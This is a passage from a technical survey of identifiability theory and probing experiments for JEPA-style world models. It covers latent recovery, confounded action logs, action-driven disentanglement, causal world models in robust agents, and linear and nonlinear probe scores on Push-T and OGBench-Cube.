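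The formula for $D$ follows from the Hermite argument. Moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2 raises the loss by $2(\rho - \rho^2)$, and moving it to a higher degree raises the loss more. An excess loss of $\delta$ therefore allows at most $D$ units of nonlinear variance. The squared term is there because the linear part may not be exactly a rotation. The latents no longer need to be Gaussian, only centred and nearly uncorrelated, with variance near 1, which explains why VICReg works too.

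When $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $\rho = 0.9$ gives $D = 0.1$ and a bound of 0.11, which is a small error when each variable has variance 1. Raising $\rho$ to 0.99 increases $D$ to about 0.91 and the bound to about 1.7. In a world with one variable, an encoder whose output was unrelated to the state would have an error of 2, so a bound of 1.7 guarantees very little.

The difference comes from the size of the minimum loss. It is 0.2 per variable at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.02 at $\rho = 0.99$, so the same excess is 9% of the minimum at the first value and 90% at the second. Frames close together in time make the loss small for both good and bad encoders. Nobody knows $\rho$ for real video, so a low loss there doesn't guarantee a good encoder.

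The theorem also requires the latent to have exactly as many coordinates as the world has true variables, but LeWorldModel uses 192 coordinates even in Two-Room, where two numbers describe the state. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* notes that when the latent has extra coordinates, making it a round Gaussian does not determine which of its directions contain the state. Klindt and colleagues varied the latent's size in a world with eight variables. Latents with too few coordinates kept only some of the variables, and recovery levelled off once the latent had eight or more. This result is encouraging, but no theorem covers latents with more coordinates than the world has variables.

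### Planning in rotated coordinates

Klindt and colleagues prove that an unknown rotation of the latent often does no harm to planning. Suppose the latent is $Qz$, where $z$ is the true state and $Q$ is the rotation, and the planner has the correct transitions in the latent's coordinates. If rotating the state leaves the cost unchanged, the best plan in the latent is also the best plan in the world. Squared distance to a goal meets this condition because the goal image passes through the same encoder, so its latent is rotated in the same way.

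The condition on costs excludes many ordinary instructions. For example, "move the ball to 30 and ignore the lamp" is a cost on one true variable, and an engineer would have to know $Q$ to write it in the latent's coordinates. Plain distance weights every variable equally once each has variance 1, so a lamp one standard deviation out of place counts as much as a ball one standard deviation from its target.

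The theorem also takes the transitions as given, so the network must still learn them.

### Worlds that are not Gaussian

The converse theorem concerns worlds whose variables are independent and stationary, with noise that does not depend on the state. Among these, only Gaussian worlds guarantee linear recovery. The proof looks for the feature $\varphi$ of a single variable that changes most slowly, since the loss selects slow features. If the variable has density $p$ and the noise has strength $K$, then

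$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{d}{dz}\left[K\,p\,\varphi'\right] = -\lambda\varphi,$$

where $\lambda$ is the feature's rate of change. Linear recovery requires the variable itself to be the slowest feature. Setting $\varphi = z$ reduces the equation to $K(\log p)' = -\lambda z$, and integrating gives $\log p = -\lambda z^2/2K$ plus a constant, which is a Gaussian.

In other worlds of this class, the slowest feature is still an increasing function of the variable, so the latent keeps the variable's values in the right order but distorts the distances between them.

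Recovery depends on how the variable moves as well as on its distribution being Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues give an example in which a variable changes sign between frames whenever it lies between −1 and 1, before the usual shrinkage and noise. Its distribution remains exactly Gaussian. At $\rho = 0.9$, however, the variable's correlation across frames is only about 0.54, while that of its square is still 0.81. The loss is therefore lower for the square, a distorted feature, than for the variable itself.

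Unequal speeds cause a related problem. Suppose a lamp drifts slowly, with $\rho = 0.99$, while a ball moves faster, with $\rho = 0.9$. The square of the lamp's position then has a correlation of 0.98, which is still higher than the ball's. A latent with two coordinates could therefore lower its loss by storing the lamp's position and its square, and leaving out the ball. Klindt and colleagues found this substitution when they trained encoders in worlds with unequal speeds. Ruling it out requires that the fastest variable lose its correlation less than twice as quickly as the slowest, but in most videos some things move much more than twice as fast as others.

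Both problems appear in their experiment with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that the encoder sees only as images. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, $R^2$ reached 0.95. But on recordings of a trained policy moving the arm towards targets, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the latent's variance.

The opposite direction, reading the angles from the latent, gave better results that depended heavily on how far apart the paired frames were:

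| Frames apart | Correlation of joint 1 | Its square | Correlation of joint 2 | $R^2$ for joint 1 | $R^2$ for joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

When the frames were two apart, a linear readout could recover nothing about joint 2 from the latent. The joints' speeds plausibly explain this, because at that spacing a squared copy of joint 1 would correlate better between frames than joint 2 does. At spacings of 16 frames or more, it would not. The squaring rule is exact only for Gaussian variables, which these angles are not, so the comparison is rough. Still, the same arm and training method gave very different latents depending on the recorded behaviour and the frame spacing.

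The converse also assumes that each variable lies on a straight line, but joint angles lie on a circle, where 359 degrees is next to 0. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* that linear recovery is possible in some non-Gaussian worlds of this kind, provided that training pushes the latents towards a distribution that fits the world instead of a Gaussian. For instance, a state spread evenly over a sphere needs latents spread evenly over a sphere. As before, recovery works when the true coordinates are the slowest features.

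They tested this on Reacher with evenly distributed angles, which form a torus, the surface of a ring. With a torus as the target, $R^2$ was 0.996 in five of ten runs and averaged about 0.60 in the other five. With a Gaussian target, it was 0.493. This comparison exaggerates how much the target's shape matters, because the Gaussian latent had only two coordinates, while the state they tried to read out consists of four numbers, the sine and cosine of each of two angles. No linear readout from two coordinates could have scored much above 0.5.

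A second experiment by Nicollier and colleagues is fairer because it gave the Gaussian latent as many coordinates as the latent with the matching target. It used a simulated pair of particles whose state had up to 128 dimensions. The matching target scored 0.967 and the Gaussian 0.795. The target's shape evidently matters, but choosing the right shape requires knowing in advance what kind of variables the world contains.

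### Does the distortion grow over time?

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, draw a much harsher conclusion from the converse. They argue that in a non-Gaussian world, a JEPA's latent has a built-in bias. The predictor feeds this bias back into itself at every step of a rollout, so the error eventually passes any limit. They propose storing physical quantities directly and advancing them with known equations of motion, which leaves only rounding error. For a bias of 0.01, they calculate that such a system stays accurate about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ times longer than a JEPA.

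The argument is mistaken because an encoder can distort the state without making the predictions wrong. Suppose an encoder stores the cube of a ball's position, and each push moves the ball by 1. A ball at 2 has the latent 8. After one push it is at 3, and the correct latent is 27. A predictor that has learned to take the cube root, add 1 and cube the result will output 27, then 64, then 125. The distortion is the same at every step, so it doesn't accumulate. Real rollouts drift because predictors are imperfect, and this can happen in a Gaussian world too.

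Dobrin and Chmiel exclude cases like the cube by assuming that the biases add up along the rollout. They note that without this assumption the error could level off. The part of their proof checked in Lean shows that if a constant bias adds up, the total eventually exceeds any tolerance.

They also derive a minimum error that doesn't depend on this assumption. It lies between 0.08 and 0.32 standard deviations across seven simulated physical systems, but it applies only to linear readouts. They transformed each variable with a formula that gives it a Gaussian distribution, rather than training an encoder. That formula preserves the order of the values, so a nonlinear readout could reverse it and recover the state.

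The rival system has a large advantage, because the proof that it recovers the state assumes that it receives the true state as input and already contains the correct laws. Dobrin and Chmiel reply that this asymmetry is intended, since reading the state from an image introduces only one error, at the start. But if a camera misplaces a ball by a centimetre, even perfect equations will generally leave its predicted position off by about a centimetre, and the figure of $10^{13}$ depends on a starting error close to the limit of computer arithmetic.

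A narrower version of their complaint holds. In a non-Gaussian world, distances in the latent space can misrepresent distances in the world, and planners that minimise distance to a goal rely on the latent distances. Klindt and colleagues saw a mild case with Reacher. They drew straight lines between the latents of start and goal images, and looked up the nearest recorded image at each point. The encoder trained on Gaussian samples gave paths about as short as those from the true angles, while the encoder trained on the policy's recordings gave longer paths.

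### Independent variables and no actions

For the question of world models, the theorem's most restrictive assumption is that every variable evolves independently. The next value of $z_1$, for example, depends only on its current value and noise. The world therefore contains no causal relations between variables for a network to learn.

This excludes even a single rolling ball, because its next position depends on its velocity, so the two do not evolve independently. A single image also doesn't show the velocity. Two balls that collide are excluded as well. The lamp and the ball qualify only if each wanders at random without affecting the other. The theorem then guarantees that the latent contains both positions. The shadow needs no coordinate of its own because the two positions determine it, but the theorem doesn't cover whether the network represents the shadow as an effect.

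The proof doesn't include actions either. Klindt and colleagues describe identifiability with actions as a different problem, in which the actions would have to move the state in every direction. The proof therefore supports the claim that the representation contains the state, for a narrow class of worlds, but not the stronger claims about actions and mechanisms.

### Removing the rotation

Even in a world that meets every assumption, the latent may mix the variables. *DSReg* illustrates the problem with a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let $c$ and $k$ be the positions of the cup and the knife, and suppose the latent's coordinates are

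$$a = \frac{c + k}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{c - k}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Raising $a$ by 1 and leaving $b$ alone corresponds to moving both objects by about 0.71. To move only the cup, a controller has to change $a$ and $b$ together in the right proportion. A controller with access to the whole latent can learn that proportion from examples, but one that acts through a single coordinate will also move the knife.

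More training will not separate the two variables, because rotating the latents does not change the loss. A standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation, so the SIGReg term stays the same. Rotation also preserves the distances between successive latents, so the rest of the loss does too. Any method for separating the variables has to use other information.

The DSReg method uses the way observations depend on the latent. Suppose an image has five pixels, and the cup's position affects the first three while the knife's affects the other two. The set of pixels a variable affects is its footprint. If the latent represents the objects in separate coordinates, a table of which coordinate affects which pixel has five entries. In the mixed latent, $a$ and $b$ each affect all five pixels, so the table has ten. DSReg searches through the possible rotations for the one whose table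 has the fewest entries.

Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. If the second variable is the brightness of the room, which affects all five pixels, the separated latent has eight entries and the mixed one still has ten. The theorem in *DSReg* requires only that no two variables have exactly the same footprint and that effects don't cancel out when variables mix. Under these conditions, if a latent is correct up to a rotation, its sparsest version matches each true variable with one coordinate, up to order and sign, which is called component-wise identifiability.

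In practice nobody has the table, so the method estimates it. It freezes a trained encoder and picks a set of reference examples. Around each one, it fits a linear model of how the observations change with the latent. It then chooses the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of these effects, because this sum is easier to optimise than a count. The encoder does not change, so a readout that uses the whole latent works exactly as well as before.

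The experiments used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent coordinate with a true variable and averages the correlations. On synthetic data with distinct footprints, DSReg scored close to the maximum at every size tested, while the latents remained mixed without it. For encoders trained on rendered images of objects, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Standard methods that use only the distribution of the latents, such as principal component analysis, left the variables almost as mixed as before. DSReg failed to separate two variables with identical footprints, as the theory predicts.

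Identical footprints may be more common than the cup and knife example suggests. The theorem counts a pixel as part of a variable's footprint if the variable ever affects it, so two objects that can each move anywhere in the picture have the same footprint. The practical method has a better chance than the theorem in such cases because it measures effects around particular examples, in which the objects are usually in different places. The benchmarks are all simulated or rendered, and none uses a physical robot.

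DSReg also depends on the conditions of the earlier theorem, because it can only remove a rotation. It can't correct an encoder that has distorted the variables nonlinearly or left one out. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the encoder only partly recovered the state, which limited the result. For variables with the same footprint, *DSReg* proposes looking for further evidence in how they change over time, or in what happens when someone intervenes on them.

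## Proofs about what actions add

The theorem by Klindt and colleagues covers worlds that have no actions and whose variables never affect one another. A planner needs to know what an agent's actions will do, and recordings that include actions might provide that knowledge. Whether they do depends largely on how the person or program making the recordings chose the actions.

### When a logged action counts as an intervention

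A network that never receives the action can at best predict an average over whatever people tend to do next. Yu (2026) shows in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that such a network's average error in forecasting the effects of chosen actions cannot fall below the mutual information between action and outcome, which is the number of bits of information the action provides about the outcome. Suppose a block moves 60% of the time when pushed and never otherwise, and half of the actions are pushes. The action then provides about 0.4 bits of information about whether the block will move, so the network's average error is at least that large no matter how much video it trains on.

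Giving the network the action removes this limit, but the forecast can still be wrong. Suppose the floor under the block is slippery half the time, and the operator can feel this but the camera can't see it. The operator pushes with probability 0.9 if the floor is slippery and 0.1 if it is not. A pushed block moves with probability 0.9 on a slippery floor and 0.3 on a rough one. Nine out of ten recorded pushes therefore happen on a slippery floor, and in the log

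$$P(\text{move} \mid \text{push}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84.$$

A planner that can't feel the floor will push on both kinds equally often, so the correct forecast for it is

$$P(\text{move} \mid do(\text{push})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

A network that fits the log perfectly will predict 0.84, and more recordings of the same kind will only bring a network's prediction closer to 0.84. The floor confounds the data because it is a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome.

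No training method can correct the error from the log alone, because a second world would produce a log with exactly the same statistics. In that world, the floor makes no difference, the operator pushes half the time, and every push moves the block with probability 0.84, so 0.84 is the right answer for a planner too. A few pushes chosen by coin toss would distinguish the two worlds.

A logged action can stand in for an intervention under three standard conditions, which Yu lists:

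- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if someone had set the same action from outside.
- **Exchangeability.** Among situations that look the same to the model, the choice of action is unrelated to how the world would respond to it.
- **Positivity.** Every action the planner considers had some chance of occurring in that situation in the recordings.

The slippery floor violates exchangeability. If a coin decides when to push, half of the pushes happen on each kind of floor, and the frequency in the log is 0.60. Making the floor visible also removes the confounding. If slippery floors look wet, the network can learn 0.9 for wet floors and 0.3 for dry ones, and both are correct forecasts for a planner. Earlier frames may also help, because a long slide indicates a slippery floor. The operator's choices cause no confounding if they depend only on information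 the model also receives.

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model with a frozen encoder, has a related weakness, because its recorded "action" is the distance the hand actually moved. Suppose the hand pushes boxes whose weight isn't visible. Heavy boxes stop the hand early, so long movements in the log tend to involve light boxes. When a planner evaluates a long movement, the model will predict what happens to a light box.

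Positivity can fail even when everything is visible. In Push-T, a skilled operator who is far from the T-shaped block nearly always moves towards it, so a network can predict the next frame from the agent's position while making almost no use of the action. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used Avoid-T, where the agent has to stay away from the block, to test models trained on such recordings. Each position and each action was familiar from training, but many of the combinations were rare, and the models did poorly. Across their tasks, performance also fell for predictors given the true state instead of images, so poor encoders can't be the whole explanation.

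### How different actions separate the variables

Klindt and colleagues recover the true state only up to a rotation, so one latent coordinate may mix the ball with the lamp. Liu and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied actions can remove the mixing. In their model of the world, each true variable $s_i$ gets its next value $s_i'$ from

$$s_i' = f_i(c_i, a, \epsilon_i),$$

where $c_i$ stands for the current values of the variables that directly influence it, $a$ is the action and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. A function $g$ turns the state into an image. The variables may influence one another, in contrast to the earlier theorem, and the functions may be nonlinear.

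The noise must be independent of the action and the previous state. This excludes the hidden slippery floor, which would be part of the noise and would also affect the operator's choice. The theorem therefore applies to data already free of confounding.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(z' \mid z, a)\right] - \lambda H(z').$$

The predictor takes the current latent $z$ and the action, and outputs a probability distribution for the next latent, $z'$. The first term is lower when the predictor assigned a high probability to the actual next latent. The second term rewards entropy, $H$, which measures how spread out the latents are. Each coordinate must lie between 0 and 1, so the encoder can't raise the entropy just by making the numbers bigger. Collapsed latents have an entropy of minus infinity, the worst possible score.

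Liu and colleagues show that LeWorldModel's loss is closely related. Its squared error is equivalent to forecasting a Gaussian with a fixed spread, and the standard Gaussian that SIGReg aims for has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same mean and covariance. But both terms of the loss stay the same when the latents rotate. A-JEPA, which Liu and colleagues derive from their theorem, lets the action change the forecast's spread as well as its centre.

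An example with two variables shows why this matters. Suppose the latent mixes the ball's position $B$ and the lamp's position $L$ into

$$u = \frac{B + L}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{B - L}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If random disturbances move the ball and the lamp independently, each with variance 1, then $u$ and $v$ also receive uncorrelated disturbances with variance 1. A predictor that forecasts each coordinate separately fits the mixed and unmixed latents equally well. Now suppose a hard push raises the variance of the ball's disturbance to 4 and leaves the lamp's at 1. The disturbances to $u$ and $v$ then have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ and a correlation of 0.6. Separate forecasts can't represent that correlation, so the mixed latent now has a higher loss than the unmixed one. A push that moved the ball further without changing the variance would not have revealed the mixing.

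The full proof also has to rule out curved mixtures. Write each true variable as a function $T_i(\mathbf{z})$ of the latent and pick two latent coordinates, $z_j$ and $z_k$. Since the predictor forecasts them separately, comparing any action with a baseline action gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\Delta q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 T_i}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_k} + \Delta q_i''\,\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j}\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_k}\right] = 0.$$

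Here $q_i$ is the log-probability of the next value of variable $i$, and $\Delta q_i'$ and $\Delta q_i''$ are the differences in its slope and curvature between the two actions. With $d$ variables, the equation has $2d$ unknown derivative terms. Each further action adds an equation, and if $2d$ of the equations are independent, every unknown must be zero. The unknowns include the products $\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j}\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_k}$, so no true variable can depend on two latent coordinates.

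This takes $2d+1$ sufficiently different actions for a world with $d$ variables, including the baseline, so a world with ten variables requires 21. Each variable can then be identified separately (component-wise identifiability), although its scale may be stretched unevenly.

### Simulations with known variables

Liu and colleagues tested A-JEPA on artificial systems with 5 to 10 variables, each influenced by itself and at most two others. Each episode had one fixed action, which affected both the average movement of the variables and their noise.

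They scored recovery with the MCC, the average correlation between latent coordinates and the true variables paired with them. They used rank correlations, which compare only the order of values, so uneven stretching doesn't lower the score. A perfect match scores 1, but poor recovery can score well above 0. A latent that mixes two independent Gaussian variables in equal parts, like $u$ and $v$ above, has an MCC of about 0.69.

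With five variables, the MCC was 0.857 with five different actions and 0.959 with fifty. The theorem's condition, which calls for 11 actions in this case, is enough for recovery, but evidently a network can come fairly close with fewer than half that many. Recovery got worse when actions changed only the average movement or only the noise, as the theory predicts. Replacing Gaussian noise with either of two heavier-tailed kinds made little difference, while uniform noise hurt recovery more.

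A-JEPA also scored far higher than models trained in the style of LeWorldModel and PLDM. This comparison favours A-JEPA because its predictor has the same form as the process that generated the data, including noise that depends on the action.

A version of A-JEPA that learns the causal graph, the list of which variables influence which, recovered the variables well but the graph only partly. Its MCC was about 0.96, while its edge F1 was only about 0.70. F1 combines precision, the share of reported links that are real, with recall, the share of real links that the model reports. Precision was high and recall moderate, so most of the model's errors were missed links rather than invented ones.

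The simulations match the theorem less closely than they appear to. The theorem requires $\lambda > 1$, which gives entropy more weight than prediction. In the simulations, results were best when prediction had 51% of the weight, and recovery was poor when it had less than 50%, the range the theorem covers. This may be because the simulations only approximated the entropy term, by comparing the real next latent with latents from other moments.

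The predictor also couldn't match the true distribution of the next latent. As Liu and colleagues describe the settings, the predicted distribution's standard deviation could not go below about 0.61, while a quantity confined between 0 and 1 never has a standard deviation above 0.5. The simulations are good evidence that the method works on data of this kind, but they are therefore weaker evidence that it works for the reason given in the proof.

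### Worlds that break the assumptions

The proof requires the actions to affect every variable. If no action affects the lamp, its $\Delta q'$ and $\Delta q''$ are always zero, and the $2d$ equations can't be independent. The same problem arises in Push-T whenever the agent is too far from the block to affect it in the next moment. With Gaussian noise, the actions must also change the variance of every variable, so pushes that differ only in how far they move things are not enough, however many there are.

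The theorem assumes that $g$ is invertible, so the image must reveal the whole state, but a single frame doesn't show velocity. As Liu and colleagues removed more of the observed coordinates in their simulations, the MCC fell from 0.958 to 0.531. Feeding the encoder two frames at a time would reveal the velocity, but the theorem also requires independent noise for each variable, and a gust of wind that changes the ball's velocity also changes its next position.

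Influences that act within a single time step cause a similar problem. LeWorldModel uses every fifth frame, so an agent can reach the block and push it between observations. A random deviation in the agent's path then affects the block's position in the same step, so the noise in the two variables is no longer independent.

Deterministic simulators have the opposite problem because they have no noise. The full state and the action determine the next state, so the log-probabilities in the proof have no slope or curvature to compare. If the encoder gets no velocity information, the ball's movement is still partly unpredictable, but this uncertainty comes from a hidden variable that persists from frame to frame, so it does not behave like fresh noise.

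Requiring $\lambda > 1$ also restricts which worlds the theorem covers. At the proof's optimum, the latents spread evenly over a cube, which makes their coordinates statistically independent. If each coordinate follows one true variable, the true variables must also be independent at any given moment. Variables that influence each other usually aren't. For example, the positions of a moving cart and the trailer it drags are strongly correlated. In such a world, no encoder reaches the optimum, so the theorem doesn't apply. At exactly $\lambda = 1$, the loss no longer requires an even spread, and the other steps of the proof seem to hold unchanged.

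Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the assumptions directly in real settings, where the true state is unknown. But A-JEPA had a higher MCC than LeWorldModel and PLDM on four simulated control tasks with camera images, which suggests the method tolerates some violations.

### Recovering the effects of actions

A predictor could keep the variables mixed and still forecast the result of every action correctly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove when this happens in a simpler kind of world, where

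$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t.$$

The matrix $A$ contains the effects of the state variables on one another, and $B$ contains the effects of the actions. States, actions and the noise $\xi_t$ are all Gaussian, and the image determines the state. The operator may respond to the state, but the noise must be independent of the action, so this theorem also assumes no confounding. The latents must follow a standard Gaussian, as SIGReg encourages. The predictor can be any continuous function, while the theorem by Klindt and colleagues allows only a trivial one.

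One condition concerns the encoder. For each direction in the state space, work out what share of the variance one can predict from the previous state and action, and let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest shares. The condition is

$$r_{\min} > r_{\max}^2.$$

The square appears because, as in the earlier theorem, nonlinear features of the state have a predictable share of at most $r_{\max}^2$. The condition therefore makes every true direction more predictable than any nonlinear feature.

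The other condition is that the operator's actions still vary in every direction once the state is known. When both conditions hold, every network that minimises the loss has the latent $Qz$ for some rotation $Q$, and its predictor outputs $Q(Az + Ba)$ for every state and action. So for linear Gaussian worlds, the model correctly predicts the average effect of any action. The rotation remains undetermined because actions here shift the average outcome but never change the noise.

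To see why the actions must vary, suppose a push adds to the ball's position, so that $B_{t+1} = B_t + A_t$, where $B_t$ is now the position and $A_t$ the push. If the operator always pushes the ball halfway back to the centre, then $A_t = -0.5B_t$, and three different rules predict the log perfectly:

- the push adds to the position ($B_{t+1} = B_t + A_t$);
- the position halves whatever the push ($B_{t+1} = 0.5B_t$);
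- the next position is the push with its sign reversed ($B_{t+1} = -A_t$).

Only the first gives the right answer for other pushes.

A little randomness in the operator's pushes makes the right rule the best one, but only by a small margin. Suppose the pushes vary around $-0.5B_t$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$. The rule that ignores the push then has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. If a planner tries pushes with a standard deviation of 1 around the same average, the rule's error is 1, which is 100 times as large. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that, whatever a model's error on the log, its error for such a planner can be $1/\sigma^2$ times larger. Not every network will make the worst kind of mistake, but a low loss can't rule it out. LeWorldModel begins training close to the rule that ignores the push, because its actions have no influence at first. In this example,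 learning to use them would lower the loss by only 0.01.

The experiments used worlds with two state variables and two action variables, and four ways of distorting the observed state, such as twisting it into a spiral. They varied how much of each action was random while keeping the overall size of the actions constant. With no randomness, the network accurately predicted the results of the operator's usual actions but made large errors for other actions. It also could not separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action. Both problems shrank as the randomness increased. The errors of a planner that used the network to choose actions for 180 reachable goals also shrank, until they nearly disappeared.

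Another test made one direction of the state gradually easier to predict. Recovery improved smoothly, with no jump at the point where $r_{\min}$ passed $r_{\max}^2$, so networks can recover the state reasonably well somewhat outside the theorem's range. These worlds are still far simpler than a robot's. Their dynamics were linear, unlike contact between objects, and each observation was two numbers instead of an image.

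### What robust agents must have learned

Another kind of proof works back from an agent's behaviour to what it must know. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after every change in a broad class. A change can fix a variable at a chosen value, shift it, or do either with some probability, and the agent knows which change has occurred.

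An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to account for how the outcome depends on its immediate causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether a pushed block will move, as in the slippery floor example. When someone makes the floor slippery, the agent bets that the block will move. The agent then learns that someone will clamp the block in place with probability $1-q$, which lowers the chance of movement from 0.9 to $0.9q$. A perfect bettor switches at $0.9q = 0.5$, or $q = 5/9$. An observer who sees only the bets can find this switching point and calculate the 0.9 from it. On a rough floor, the agent bets that the block will stay put. If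 someone will drag the block away with probability $1-q$, the chance that it stays put is $0.7q$. The bet switches at $0.7q = 0.5$, or $q = 5/7$, from which the observer can calculate that the block moves with probability 0.3. Since the two probabilities differ, the floor affects the movement.

For a perfect agent, this method recovers the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's payoff, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to choose good actions after such changes.

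Their proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, as when someone bets on a block without touching it, so it doesn't cover a robot that pushes the block. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, including tasks with many steps and partial observations. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm that recovers the model from the decisions of a perfectly adaptable agent, except for the probabilities of the variables that the agent's action affects directly. For a robot, those probabilities describe how its push moves the block, which is what an action-conditioned JEPA is supposed to learn.

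Neither theorem shows that a given JEPA contains a causal model, because both apply only to agents that are already robust. Nobody has shown that a JEPA is robust to every change to every relevant variable, and the failures that Nam and colleagues found are evidence against this. A JEPA is also not an agent on its own, so the theorems would apply to the JEPA together with the separate planner that uses its forecasts to choose actions. They would not show that the causal model is in the JEPA's latent. Richens and Everitt use "learned" to mean that the agent's decisions across all the changes contain the same information as the causal model.

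How much an agent must know also depends on what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can be optimal over a single step without having learned how its actions change the state. Success on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a world model.

The theorems are more useful for ruling things out. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so no agent trained only on such data can be robust in their sense. The slippery-floor log, for example, could have come from a world where a planner's pushes succeed 60% of the time or from one where they succeed 84% of the time, and a JEPA trained only on that log would make the same forecast in both.

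## What probes of the latent show

The theorems describe idealised worlds and may not apply to Push-T or a kitchen filmed by a robot. With a simulator, researchers can test more directly whether the latent contains the true state, because the simulator supplies that state for every frame. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict the state from the latent.

### Training and scoring a probe

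To build a probe for the angle of the block in Push-T, a researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on thousands of recorded frames and pairs each latent $z_n$ with the true angle $y_n$. A linear probe predicts

$$\hat y_n = w \cdot z_n + b,$$

which for LeWorldModel means 192 weights and one offset. The researcher picks the values that minimise the squared error, usually with a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression). A nonlinear probe replaces the formula with a small neural network. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), which follows LeWorldModel's protocol, fits its probes on 50,000 latents and tests them on 5,000. Its nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 256 units.

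The usual scores are the correlation $r$ between predicted and true values on the test frames, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so a probe that always predicted twice the true value would have an $r$ of 1 and a poor $R^2$. For a well-fitted linear probe, $R^2$ is close to $r^2$.

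Maes and colleagues use linear probes to test whether information is linearly accessible, and nonlinear probes to test whether it is present at all, even in a form a linear probe can't read. A nonlinear probe can do more of the computation itself, so less of its success can be attributed to the latent. *OnlyAct* (2026), which compares ways of representing actions, uses linear probes for this reason.

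### LeWorldModel's scores

On Push-T, Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM for three quantities. The table gives the correlation $r$.

| Quantity | Probe | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | Linear | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Agent position | Nonlinear | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Block position | Linear | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Block position | Nonlinear | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
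| Block angle | Linear | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| Block angle | Nonlinear | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

LeWorldModel scores higher than PLDM throughout, with the widest gap on the block's angle. A linear probe explains about 81% of the variance in the angle for LeWorldModel and 56% for PLDM. A nonlinear probe explains 98% and 94%, so PLDM's latent also encodes the angle, but less linearly.

DINO-WM's poor linear score for the agent's position may reflect how the probe was fitted more than what the latent contains. The probe's mean squared error was 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWorldModel, but the correlations were almost the same. The other errors suggest that Maes and colleagues scaled each quantity to a variance of 1, in which case always guessing the average would give an error of 1. DINO-WM's probe predictions rose and fell with the true position but were badly off in scale or offset.

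The results are more mixed on OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube. For LeWorldModel, a nonlinear probe recovers the position of the cube ($r$ = 0.999) and of the robot's hand (0.998), but hardly recovers the hand's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis (0.213). For DINO-WM, the same probe reaches 0.917 on the hand's yaw, so the frames contain enough information to predict it, and LeWorldModel's encoder evidently drops most of that information. The cube's own yaw is not recovered well from any model. Maes and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of encoding fine rotations, but a plain cube also looks the same after a quarter turn, so the frames may not determine its yaw.

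A nonlinear probe on DINO-WM's latents predicts the velocity of the arm's joints with an $r$ of 0.852, even though a still frame shows no motion. A scripted policy moved the arm in these recordings, so a given pose usually went with a given movement. The probe most likely learned which movement the script makes from each pose, and it would probably fail under a different policy.

Maes and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw the frame from a single latent, without letting it influence the encoder. The decoder is in effect a nonlinear probe for the whole frame. They then gave the model three real frames, ran the predictor forward with the recorded actions, and decoded the predicted latents. On Push-T, the decoded frames tracked the real agent and block closely. On OGBench-Cube, the decoded frames kept the scene's layout and the cube's movement but lost finer detail such as the gripper's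 angle, which is consistent with the low yaw score.

Decoded pictures can mislead, since a decoder can supply detail that the latent lacks. If the arm has the same shape and colour in every training picture, the decoder can learn to draw that shape and colour whether or not the latent encodes them.

### Present, linear and separate

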